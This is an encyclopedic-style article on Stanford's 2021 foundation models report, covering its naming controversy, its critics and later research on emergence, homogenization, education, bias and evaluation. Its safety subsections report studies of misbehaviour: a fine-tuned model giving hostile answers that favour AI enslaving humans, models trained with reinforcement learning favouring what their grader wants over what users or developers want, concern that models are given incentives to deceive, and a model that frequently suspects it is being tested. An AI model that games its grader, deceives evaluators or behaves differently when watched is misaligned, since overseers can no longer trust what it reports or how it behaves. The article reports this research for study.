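# "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models": the 2021 Stanford report and the work that followed it

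## The report, its central argument and the dispute over its name

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, is a report of more than 200 pages on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that developers train once, at great expense, and then put to many uses. Well-known examples in 2021 were BERT, a language model from Google, and GPT-3, a much larger one from OpenAI. More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University wrote the report, which they published in August 2021 as the university launched its Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They coined the term "foundation model" for these systems. The term drew sharp objections at the time, some to the word and some to the technology, but it has since spread through research and industry and into legislation.

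### From a copy of GPT-3 to a research center

The center grew out of a plan to copy GPT-3. In the winter of 2020–21, Stanford computer scientists Chris Ré and Percy Liang wondered why the university should not train such a model itself. A group of students and postdocs started with GPT-2, its smaller predecessor, which they expected to be easy. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student, recalled in Stanford's *Podcast episode: Rishi Bommasani* (2022) that it took them six or seven months. Some training runs collapsed when the model reached 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Published papers hardly mentioned the problem. The team found the cause partly by comparing its code with the public code of EleutherAI, an online collective.

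Liang came to think that a replica would be worth less than a broader study, and in the spring of 2021 he asked around the university to see who else was interested. The informal community that formed that March included AI researchers and people from medicine, law, economics and ethics, and it became CRFM. The range of things GPT-3 could do had persuaded Liang. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," he said on the CS224U Podcast (*Podcast episode: Percy Liang*, 2022).

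The report started as one-page notes that Liang requested from each area represented in the group. Nobody kept to a page, and over the following months the notes grew into 26 sections in four parts, covering capabilities, applications, technology and society. A separate team wrote each section. Liang devised the framing, and he and Bommasani led the writing. Bommasani also looked for links between sections and held them to a common standard. According to the introduction, not every author holds every view in the report. Many readers missed this. Chris Potts, a linguist who led the section on philosophy, complained that people on Twitter credited the report to Stanford's entire computer science department, although economists had written the economics section and medical faculty had worked on the healthcare section.

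The center's parent, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), announced it on August 18 in *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). The center had more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. One of its main aims was to develop open tools for training and evaluating models, because a few companies held most of the necessary expertise and computing power and often released neither data nor code. The same day, in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), Liang called the new foundation "shaky" because people were building on a handful of models that nobody fully understood.

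### What the term means

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to many tasks. The definition sets no minimum size and does not mention language. Bommasani and colleagues give as examples BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. They concede that the underlying techniques had existed for decades.

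Self-supervised learning means training a model on a task that a computer can derive from unlabeled data. BERT, for example, learned to predict missing words from the words around them, as in "I like ____ sprouts". Other language models predict the next word from the words before it. In both cases the correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This was the main advance on earlier practice in computer vision, where researchers had trained models on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and then reused them for other tasks. The cost of labeling had limited how far that approach could scale. Without that limit, developers could make use of faster chips and of the Transformer, a 2017 network design suited to those chips.

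Adaptation makes the trained model perform a particular task, such as summarizing documents. A developer may train it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning) or just write instructions for it. For a product, the developer usually adds other parts, such as rules that restrict the output, a filter for abusive language, and a check of the answers against reliable documents. The 2021 report treats adaptation as essential. In their online summary of the report, Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as unfinished and advise against using them directly in most cases.

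GPT-3 made one kind of adaptation, in-context learning, much easier. A user could describe a new task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would often make a passable attempt without further training. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had not shown this ability to a comparable degree, and OpenAI had neither trained GPT-3 specifically for it nor expected it.

### Emergence and homogenization

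The report's central argument rests on two terms, emergence and homogenization. Emergence, as the report uses the word, means that training produces behavior that nobody explicitly built. Later writers often use it more narrowly, for an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. Homogenization means that many applications come to depend on the same methods or the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues describe the previous thirty years of AI as three steps, each with more emergence and more homogenization than the last.

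Machine learning, which took hold in the 1990s, was the first stage. Programmers stopped specifying how to perform a task, and the method instead emerged as an algorithm learned from examples. A single algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. For images and sentences, however, experts still had to write code that converted the raw data into features the algorithm could use.

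Starting around 2010, deep learning removed much of that work. Neural networks took in raw pixels, and features emerged during training. Different applications shared an architecture, meaning the general design of the network.

With foundation models, abilities such as in-context learning emerge, and applications share the trained model itself. The report places the turning point around 2019. Self-supervised language modeling had been one specialty within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, but afterwards nearly everyone in the field used it. By 2021 almost all the leading NLP systems were adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

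When many applications share a model, an improvement to it benefits all of them at once, and fields with little data of their own, such as medicine and law, can draw on what it has learned elsewhere. But the applications also inherit its defects. This would be tolerable if engineers understood the model well enough to find a defect and repair it in one place. Emergence makes that hard because nobody designed the model's abilities, so nobody has a list of them or of the ways they fail. The report therefore concludes that rapid homogenization around such models is "risky business". To illustrate the stakes, it cites Google's search engine, which had four billion users and already relied partly on BERT.

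The report's argument is strongest as a warning about how little is understood about foundation models. Its claim that every adapted model inherits every flaw is weaker, because the report also says that a model capable of toxic output may be acceptable if developers take precautions later on. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a defect reaches the user, and researchers have since begun to run them.

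The report divides the development and use of a foundation model into five stages to show where precautions could be taken: people create data, someone curates it into datasets, a developer trains the model, the same organization or another adapts it, and somebody deploys the resulting system to users. There is therefore no single answer to whether a model is "ethical", since the data may be objectionable and the final product harmless, or the reverse. Deployment is also a separate decision from training, and according to the report, a model unfit for public use may still be worth studying.

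### How the authors chose the name

In October 2021, Bommasani and Liang explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models* how the group had chosen the term. The group first considered existing terms, but "large language model" left out systems that handle images, code or proteins, "self-supervised model" referred only to the training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything of interest happened after pretraining. It then considered new names, including base model, platform model, inframodel, polymodel, pluripotent model and universal model. After several weeks of debate and a tournament open to everyone in the center, "foundation model" won, though it was not everyone's favorite.

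The authors chose the word "foundation" for two reasons. Builders lay a foundation first, and it is of little use until they build on it. It also has to be sound, because a bad one endangers everything above it. They avoided "foundational" because it suggested that the models supply the basic principles of AI. They pointed out that one can speak of shaky foundations but hardly of something "shaky and foundational". Many readers missed the distinction, and "foundational model" remains a common mistake.

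They also wanted a name that would convey a "paradigm shift" to people outside machine learning. Researchers still dispute whether there had been one. When Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said there had not, because learning from a large body of text in the hope that it helps with something else had been the premise since the word embeddings of 2013. Potts judged a paradigm shift by whether a field stops asking its old questions, and he thought his had. The problem he used to work on, classifying sentences as positive or negative, had become peripheral. The report's claim is closer to Potts's, since it conceded that the technique was old and based its case on how research and deployment had changed.

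### Objections to the word

CRFM held a workshop on August 23 and 24, 2021, less than a week after the launch. The program on the Stanford CRFM (2021) website lists speakers from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Facebook as well as universities. Some critics also took part. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in AI ethics, gave a keynote entitled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", and Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined a panel. Other critics raised their objections outside the workshop.

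Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, called the change of name "an attempt at erasure" in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*. She said that Stanford had renamed large language models. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of those models, and Whittaker argued that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history.

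Bommasani and Liang accepted that the new term might obscure the earlier criticism. They replied that writers who use it should also discuss that history, and that the word "foundation" made the criticism more serious because so much would now depend on the models. They did not mean "foundation model" to replace "large language model" where the older term was accurate. They were right that the two terms cover different things, and Tech Brew had to correct its article for implying that all foundation models are language models. The report's opening paragraph also cites the paper at the center of Gebru's dispute. But part of Whittaker's objection still stands, because none of this helps a reader who meets only the new term, and in 2021 the best-known foundation models were all language models or closely related to them.

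Mitchell made a simpler complaint in a June 2022 tweet, which the AI Now Institute later quoted. She told newcomers that "foundation model" was not a recognized term in machine learning and that people had generally said "base models". Stanford had considered "base model" but did not choose it. Practitioners still use that term, mostly for a pretrained model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

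The dispute over the name also reflected suspicion of the university's ties to the technology industry. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker argued that the industry's dominance of AI research put critical researchers in a "treacherous position", inside universities as well as outside. Potts had thought of the Stanford group as a counterweight to the big companies, and was surprised that critics on Twitter treated it as another beneficiary of them. Bommasani agreed in the Stanford podcast that the ties were real, and said the authors could have stated that no particular funding supported the report.

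In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis took the word "foundation" literally, as something one can rely on. Programmers can build a word processor, they argued, because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability, whereas the new models worked impressively at times and failed foolishly at others. The Stanford researchers had admitted that they did not understand the quality of the foundation, so Marcus and Davis questioned why they called it one.

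The reply was that "foundation" describes what a model is for and is not an endorsement of it. This is consistent, but the word still has its connotations, which were part of the reason it was chosen. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. In the section on security, Bommasani and colleagues also compare foundation models to operating systems, as something to aim for. The complaint about reliability still stands, and Liang, the center's director, went further by making it himself. He said on the CS224U Podcast in 2022 that the current generation would "never be correct by construction", because its abilities had come from training and nobody had constructed them.

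Malik objected to treating the models as a foundation for AI as a whole. At the workshop he called them "castles in the air". His written commentary, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021), is milder. He likes the core idea of training a big general model and then fine-tuning it, and points out that his own group did this for object detection in 2014. He rejects the claim that language models provide a template for all AI research, but allows that the authors may not have intended anything so strong. Bommasani and Liang confirmed that they had not, saying that a foundation model is one component of an AI system and that they did not believe such models alone were the foundation of AI.

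### Whether to use the models, and what else to study

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had written the paper on the dangers of large language models with Gebru and others. She asked about the workshop, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech likewise thought the name presupposed that the models were inevitable.

Bommasani and Liang replied that the current trajectory was not inevitable, and that they wanted to change how companies collected data and who had access to the models. In 2022 Bommasani added that "inevitable" was an odd word for things that already existed. That answers Riedl better than it answers Bender, who was asking whether anyone should use the models. The ten questions that CRFM set for the workshop concern who might benefit, how to reduce harm, how to share power and what norms should govern release, but none is directly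 about whether to do without the models. Bender's charge fits the workshop better than the report, which goes a little further by giving universities a part in deciding when to prohibit particular steps, from curating data to deployment.

Bender also feared that exaggerated claims for these models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Marcus and Davis agreed, and thought Stanford's backing increased the danger. Malik said that, in his experience, AI researchers over-invest in the current paradigm, so it might make sense for companies to pursue large language models while universities tried many other things.

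Stanford replied that members of the center also worked on unrelated and even contradictory approaches, and that these could be combined with foundation models. For instance, a model might quickly propose candidate solutions, and a slower, more formal method would then check them.

The critics foresaw much of this. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had ended entire types of research. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, recalled that a major conference in December 2023 had little besides work on prompting and evaluating language models. The nineteen interviews covered only part of the field, and some of the researchers welcomed the change; Potts thought it should be an incredible moment for linguistics. Those who described abandoned work attributed it to BERT, then GPT-3, then ChatGPT. A different name for the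 models, or no center at Stanford, would probably have made little difference. In 2025, Bender still considered the turn to chatbots a dead end.

### Predictions about ability

Some of the criticism was about what the models would be able to do and didn't depend on their name. Much of that criticism now looks wrong.

Marcus and Davis described the models of 2021 as closer to parlor tricks than to intelligence. They asked GPT-3 to continue a story in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who had found that BERT completed "A robin is not a" with the word "bird". In response to these failures, Marcus and Davis listed seven things that a general intelligence would need, including a running record of the state of the world, common sense about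 time, space and causes, and the ability to reason about human values.

Marcus and Davis claimed more specifically that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database, so it was not obvious how to make one convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, found in late 2023 that the latest GPT models still made mistakes when multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. Later models no longer have that weakness, and developers now routinely connect them to calculators, search engines and databases, so they can do such currency conversions. Marcus and Davis also claimed that foundation models could not match specialized programs at games such as Go and poker "on their own", a qualification that makes this claim harder to judge.

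Potts had started with much the same suspicion. When he first got access to GPT-3, he gave it logic questions to show his group that it was a party trick. After several attempts, he had to tell them it was more than that. This was one person's informal test, but he was trying to make the model fail.

Malik's prediction was about grounding, the connection between words and the physical world. He cited the view of some cognitive scientists that intelligence arises from an agent sensing and acting in its surroundings, as a baby does, and he doubted that an approach that neglected this could go beyond "narrow" AI. Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding was important but replied that foundation models could have it. They mentioned CLIP, MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT, which combined a language model with a neural model of physical dynamics. CLIP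 and MERLOT add perception, but neither acts on anything, which was half of Malik's point, and the report acknowledges that robotics lacked enough data of the right kind. Models that learned mostly from text have nevertheless gone well beyond narrow tasks, so Malik was wrong about how far one could get without a body, though he may still be right about machines that have to move around in the world.

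Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning, asked what scientific principle would let foundation models escape the theoretical limits of methods that learn from data alone. Bommasani later said that he and his coauthors had left causality out on purpose because they were not writing a survey of all AI, but this did not answer Pearl's question.

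## What the report claimed and how it has held up

The report's section on capabilities covers language, vision, robotics, reasoning and interaction, and ends with a philosophical discussion of whether a model could understand language. The section on applications covers healthcare, law and education. Eleven sections on technology range from network design to interpretability, and six on society cover fairness, misuse, the environment, law, economics and ethics. Much of this surveys earlier work, but the report also makes forecasts and causal claims, and five years of experiments and events now provide evidence on several of them.

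### Emergence

The report defined emergence as behavior that nobody explicitly built. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who otherwise liked the report, objected that this definition better describes self-organizing systems, which tend to produce emergence. Under the report's definition, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent. Steinhardt reserved the word for a change in kind that follows from a change in quantity, as when ice melts because the temperature has risen. His definition implies that some abilities will arrive suddenly as models grow. He cited arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 over a thirtyfold increase in model size.

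Wei, Tay and colleagues took a similar line in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then far above it. Bommasani and Liang, who had popularized the broader meaning of the term, were among the coauthors who adopted this narrower one.

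A year later, three other Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) whether the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is that probability to the tenth power. A model that is right on 50% of tokens scores 0.1%, one at 70% scores 3%, and one at 90% scores 35%. On a chart of these scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy per token has improved steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred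 under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

This is a good reason to distrust a sudden jump on a chart, but the jump can still matter. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and partial credit does not help the person using it. In practice, a smoother measure helps with forecasting, because it can show that a model is getting close to an ability before the all-or-nothing score changes.

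The report's broader meaning of emergence does not depend on jumps, and some of the best recent evidence for it comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favor of AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Nobody had trained the model to be hostile, and testing the code it wrote would not have revealed the hostility. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

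### Homogenization

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of those applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) are rejected by all three. If the employers share one model that makes the same errors for each, all three reject the same 10%, a hundred times as many. No employer could see this in its own records, because its error rate is 10% in both cases.

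*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested the report's claim with this ratio, which divides the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected by chance. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere no more often than chance predicts. The team first trained simple classifiers on German credit records and US census data, for tasks such as predicting who had a job and who had health insurance. They compared classifiers for different tasks that learned from the same people's records with classifiers that learned from separate samples of the same population. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio, even though error rates were almost the same in both conditions. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

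Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on whether classifiers failed on the same people. The team built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, adapting some from CLIP and training others with the same architecture from scratch. The ones trained from scratch failed on the same people more often, contrary to the team's expectation, perhaps because CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted versions from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. Training a small classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP homogenized outcomes more than fine-tuning the whole model, and the same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Yet a method that altered only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters produced about as little homogenization as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters does not explain the effect.

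Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, CRFM's public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. The team then used real résumés to simulate hiring for a single job. Twenty employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices of applicants had been independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of the difference is error.

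*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) traces some of this agreement to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. In the study, ten open models, each from a different developer, chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained versions of the same models excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills and qualifications, which is what an employer wants from a screening tool.

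The largest body of evidence from actual hiring concerns an older technology than foundation models. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics used small classifiers, usually a separate one for each job. Among people who applied for ten positions, its software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. The researchers also reran the classifiers as if everyone had applied for every position, and found that every applicant would have passed at least one. But people would have had to submit 25 applications each for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

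All these figures count people who fail a screen, not people who end up without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that three employers with one vacancy each will hire three people whether or not they share an algorithm, because the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. A shared algorithm may therefore change who is left without work, but not how many people are. The earlier example of three employers produces its dramatic result only because each employer rejects everyone below a fixed standard, however many vacancies remain.

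They take more seriously another objection, that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would supply. Raghavan had helped make that case five years earlier in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which proved that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The simulations by Kim and colleagues support the objection less clearly. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest model from each company, even though those models' errors were correlated. Applicants who received offers did best with a single shared model, because they tended to get several offers and could choose.

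The report was right that errors would be correlated, but sharing one foundation model is only part of the reason, since models from rival companies also make more similar errors as they improve. The harm depends on whether the systems are allocating something limited. When there is a fixed number of jobs, a job that one applicant loses goes to another. But if every phone line and voice assistant relies on speech recognition that cannot recognize someone's dialect, that person loses access to all of them and nobody else benefits.

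Steinhardt raised a problem that none of these experiments measure, which is that data and models are slow to replace once many products depend on them. He estimated that a new ability took between six months and five years to go from its first signs to wide use, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a technology.

### Safety

Four contributors wrote the report's section on AI safety. Researchers in that field had worried mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward and may find a harmful way to do so. A language model that only predicts the next token has no such reward to pursue, but the four argued that it might develop goals anyway. People write to persuade, so a model that predicts persuasive text well may acquire a general ability to argue, which the right prompt could bring out. A robot trained to imitate people in videos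 might try to punch its operator if the videos included boxing.

Betley's experiment gives this argument some support, because the fine-tuning consisted of ordinary next-token prediction on code and still changed what the model appeared to favor. But GPT-4o had already been through other kinds of training, so prediction was not the only influence. The clearest recent evidence of goal-directed behavior involves rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. This is closer to Steinhardt's prediction that training models on human ratings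 would give them more incentive to deceive. The safety section mentioned new training methods as a possible source of goals but focused mostly on imitation.

The report gave three reasons why a foundation model's abilities are hard to forecast. First, people can use the model in ways that nobody has listed. Second, its abilities change in unexpected ways with scale. Third, the same model's result on the same task may depend on the wording of the prompt. For example, GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers. A tester who sees a model fail therefore cannot conclude that the model is unable to do the task.

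*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* did not discuss the possibility that a model may recognize a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure alone does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Testers now have to ask whether the behavior they observe is representative, as well as whether they have overlooked an ability, which was the concern in 2021.

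The section described two routes to catastrophe. The first is a higher-stakes form of homogenization, in which the same model runs several critical systems, such as weapons, power supply and a large part of the economy, and an unfamiliar situation makes them all fail together. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a backup model from another company would give less protection than one might hope, although those results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from running a power grid. In the second, institutions use capable models to maximize something easy to measure, such as profit or GDP, and damage what the measure leaves out. The report compared this to recommender systems that maximize engagement at the expense of users' well-being. Neither catastrophe has happened, but Højmark's experiment shows a small version of the second problem inside a training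 run, where the grader's approval stands in for what people want.

### Reasoning

In their section on reasoning, Bommasani and colleagues expected foundation models to do better than earlier learning systems at proving theorems, because a language model can write any next step while a separate program gives it the statements that remain to be proved. Earlier systems had restricted the solver to a list of known theorems to limit its choices. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, but someone proving a theorem can add any line to a diagram, invent a lemma or borrow a result from another field. Bommasani and colleagues also hoped that techniques would carry over between subjects, since a plan for synthesizing a drug and a proof in logic can have the same tree structure. They saw obstacles in the shortage of good training data and the models' tendency to work out the next small step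 without an overall plan.

The hope has come true on a larger scale than the section suggested. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, also with a Lean proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

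In both results, a model writes freely and a program verifies the outcome, as the report described. The report also treated connecting symbols with images as essential, so that "isosceles triangle" would mean more to a model than a string of letters. A Lean proof contains no images, but the models behind these results may still have benefited from training on pictures, so it remains unclear whether that connection is essential.

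### Education

The education section started from a shortage of data. Developers of teaching software had needed a large dataset for each task, and even courses with millions of students did not supply enough. A foundation model could learn mathematics or programming from other sources. One such system had already graded a Stanford computer science midterm as effectively as human teaching assistants. The report argued that working out why a student had gone wrong would be harder. For example, a student who says that 26 + 19 is 315 has added each column separately and written the results side by side.

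In *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio of Microsoft Research rejected the premise that education for everyone calls for more efficient technology that can spread quickly across subjects and schools. They argued that the models were unlikely to bring learners the promised benefits and might introduce new harms.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested both sides in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a study of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a plain chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints, and some without AI. The plain version raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. The students then took an exam without help. Compared with students who had practiced without AI, those who had used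 the plain version scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

The trial supports Blodgett and Madaio on the benefits, at least for this use, because neither version improved what students could do by themselves. It also confirms a worry raised in the report, that teachers would struggle to tell a student's work from a model's. A newer model than GPT-4 might explain better, but many students used GPT-4 to get answers, and a more accurate model would not change that. The hints show that software design can prevent much of the damage.

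### Bias in a model and harm to a person

The report's section on fairness defines an intrinsic bias as a property of the foundation model that can lead to harm later, such as a stereotype it has absorbed or a dialect missing from its training data. An extrinsic harm is what someone suffers from a particular application. The report's examples include translation software that defaults to male pronouns and medical software that misses conditions more often in minority patients. The distinction matters because a foundation model may pass through several companies before it reaches a user. Someone treated unfairly by an application may be able to complain only to its developer, who may be unable to fix the underlying model.

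The report predicted that intrinsic bias would account for much of the eventual harm, since adaptation is usually light. The hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, which measured the same models before and after post-training, complicates this prediction. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 percentage points less often than white ones; after post-training the gap was 0.2 points. IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against Black applicants to 1 point in their favor. But eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants after post-training, and Granite 4 went from no age bias to a gap of 10 points. Testing only the base models would therefore have been misleading about both racial and age bias.

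The pymetrics records also show why harm is easier to find by looking at a particular use. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below four fifths of the rate for the most favored group. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. But Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately and found that 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

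### Startups and big technology companies

The report's introduction predicted that the cost of building foundation models would keep rising, and that even startups (it named OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs) would "find it difficult to compete" with the big technology companies. The section on ethics, which had different authors, was less pessimistic and listed venture-funded startups among the organizations most capable of producing competitive models.

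The introduction was right about the cost. The report quoted an estimate of more than $4.6 million for training GPT-3. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2 securities filing. That figure covers years of contracts rather than one training run, so the two aren't directly comparable, but no university or ordinary startup could sign such contracts.

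The forecast about competition was wrong for at least two of the three companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT and led the industry. Anthropic's revenue, according to the same filing, reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The report underestimated how much money investors would give a startup. Some of that money came from the companies expected to shut startups out. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, and all three rent computing power to the companies they backed.

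## HELM and the Transparency Index: measuring models and their makers

The 2021 report called for researchers to judge foundation models by more than accuracy and for developers to document their data and models. CRFM acted on the first recommendation in November 2022, when it released HELM, a framework for testing many models under the same conditions. It acted on the second in October 2023, when it launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from MIT and Princeton. The index scores companies on how much they disclose. A few months before the launch, members of the center had graded developers against the draft of the EU's AI Act.

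### How HELM tests a model

In 2022 it was hard to compare language models because each developer chose its own tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that the original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common. Several other models had no public results. Even results on a shared dataset were hard to compare if one developer had fine-tuned its model for the test and another had only prompted it. The details of a prompt could change a model's accuracy on the same test from 30% to 80%.

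HELM's unit of testing is the scenario, a combination of task, domain and language. In the NarrativeQA scenario, for instance, a model answers questions in English about stories from books and movie scripts. A metric is a quality that the testers measure within a scenario, and HELM has seven:

- accuracy;
- calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- robustness, the model's worst-case accuracy when testers add typos and similar disturbances;
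- fairness, its worst-case accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect;
- bias in the text it produces;
- toxicity in that text;
- efficiency.

Earlier benchmarks mostly measured accuracy and left qualities such as toxicity to separate datasets. Liang and colleagues wanted to apply all seven of their metrics to each of 16 core scenarios, so that trade-offs between the metrics would be visible. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of metric and scenario. Another 26 scenarios examined particular abilities and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the memorization of copyrighted text.

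The team tested 30 models from 12 organizations on these 42 scenarios. Every model received the same simple prompts, with five worked examples before the question. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. The tests used more than 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

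The HELM team acknowledged that identical prompts do not suit every model equally. The problem became more obvious once companies offered chat assistants. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) reported in *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor to the original benchmark, that assistants were often too wordy for automatic scoring and lost points when they gave correct answers in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed instructions less well. The team defended the strict scoring, arguing that a program reading the output may not be able to ignore a stray sentence as a person can.

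### Findings from 2022

HELM's scores are now out of date because the most accurate model it tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came out before ChatGPT. Two of the findings have stayed relevant longer.

HELM's results suggested that instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was valuable. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, alongside a model from Microsoft and Nvidia that was ten times its size. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, the Anthropic model and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 were the only instruction-tuned models in the test. Two models are weak evidence, especially as OpenAI had published little about how it built its own, but developers now use instruction tuning routinely.

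The other finding was that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, consistently performed worse than models with restricted access. Liang and colleagues noted that recent open releases had narrowed the gap and that it might grow or shrink again. They wanted to keep measuring it because it indicates how much power a few companies hold.

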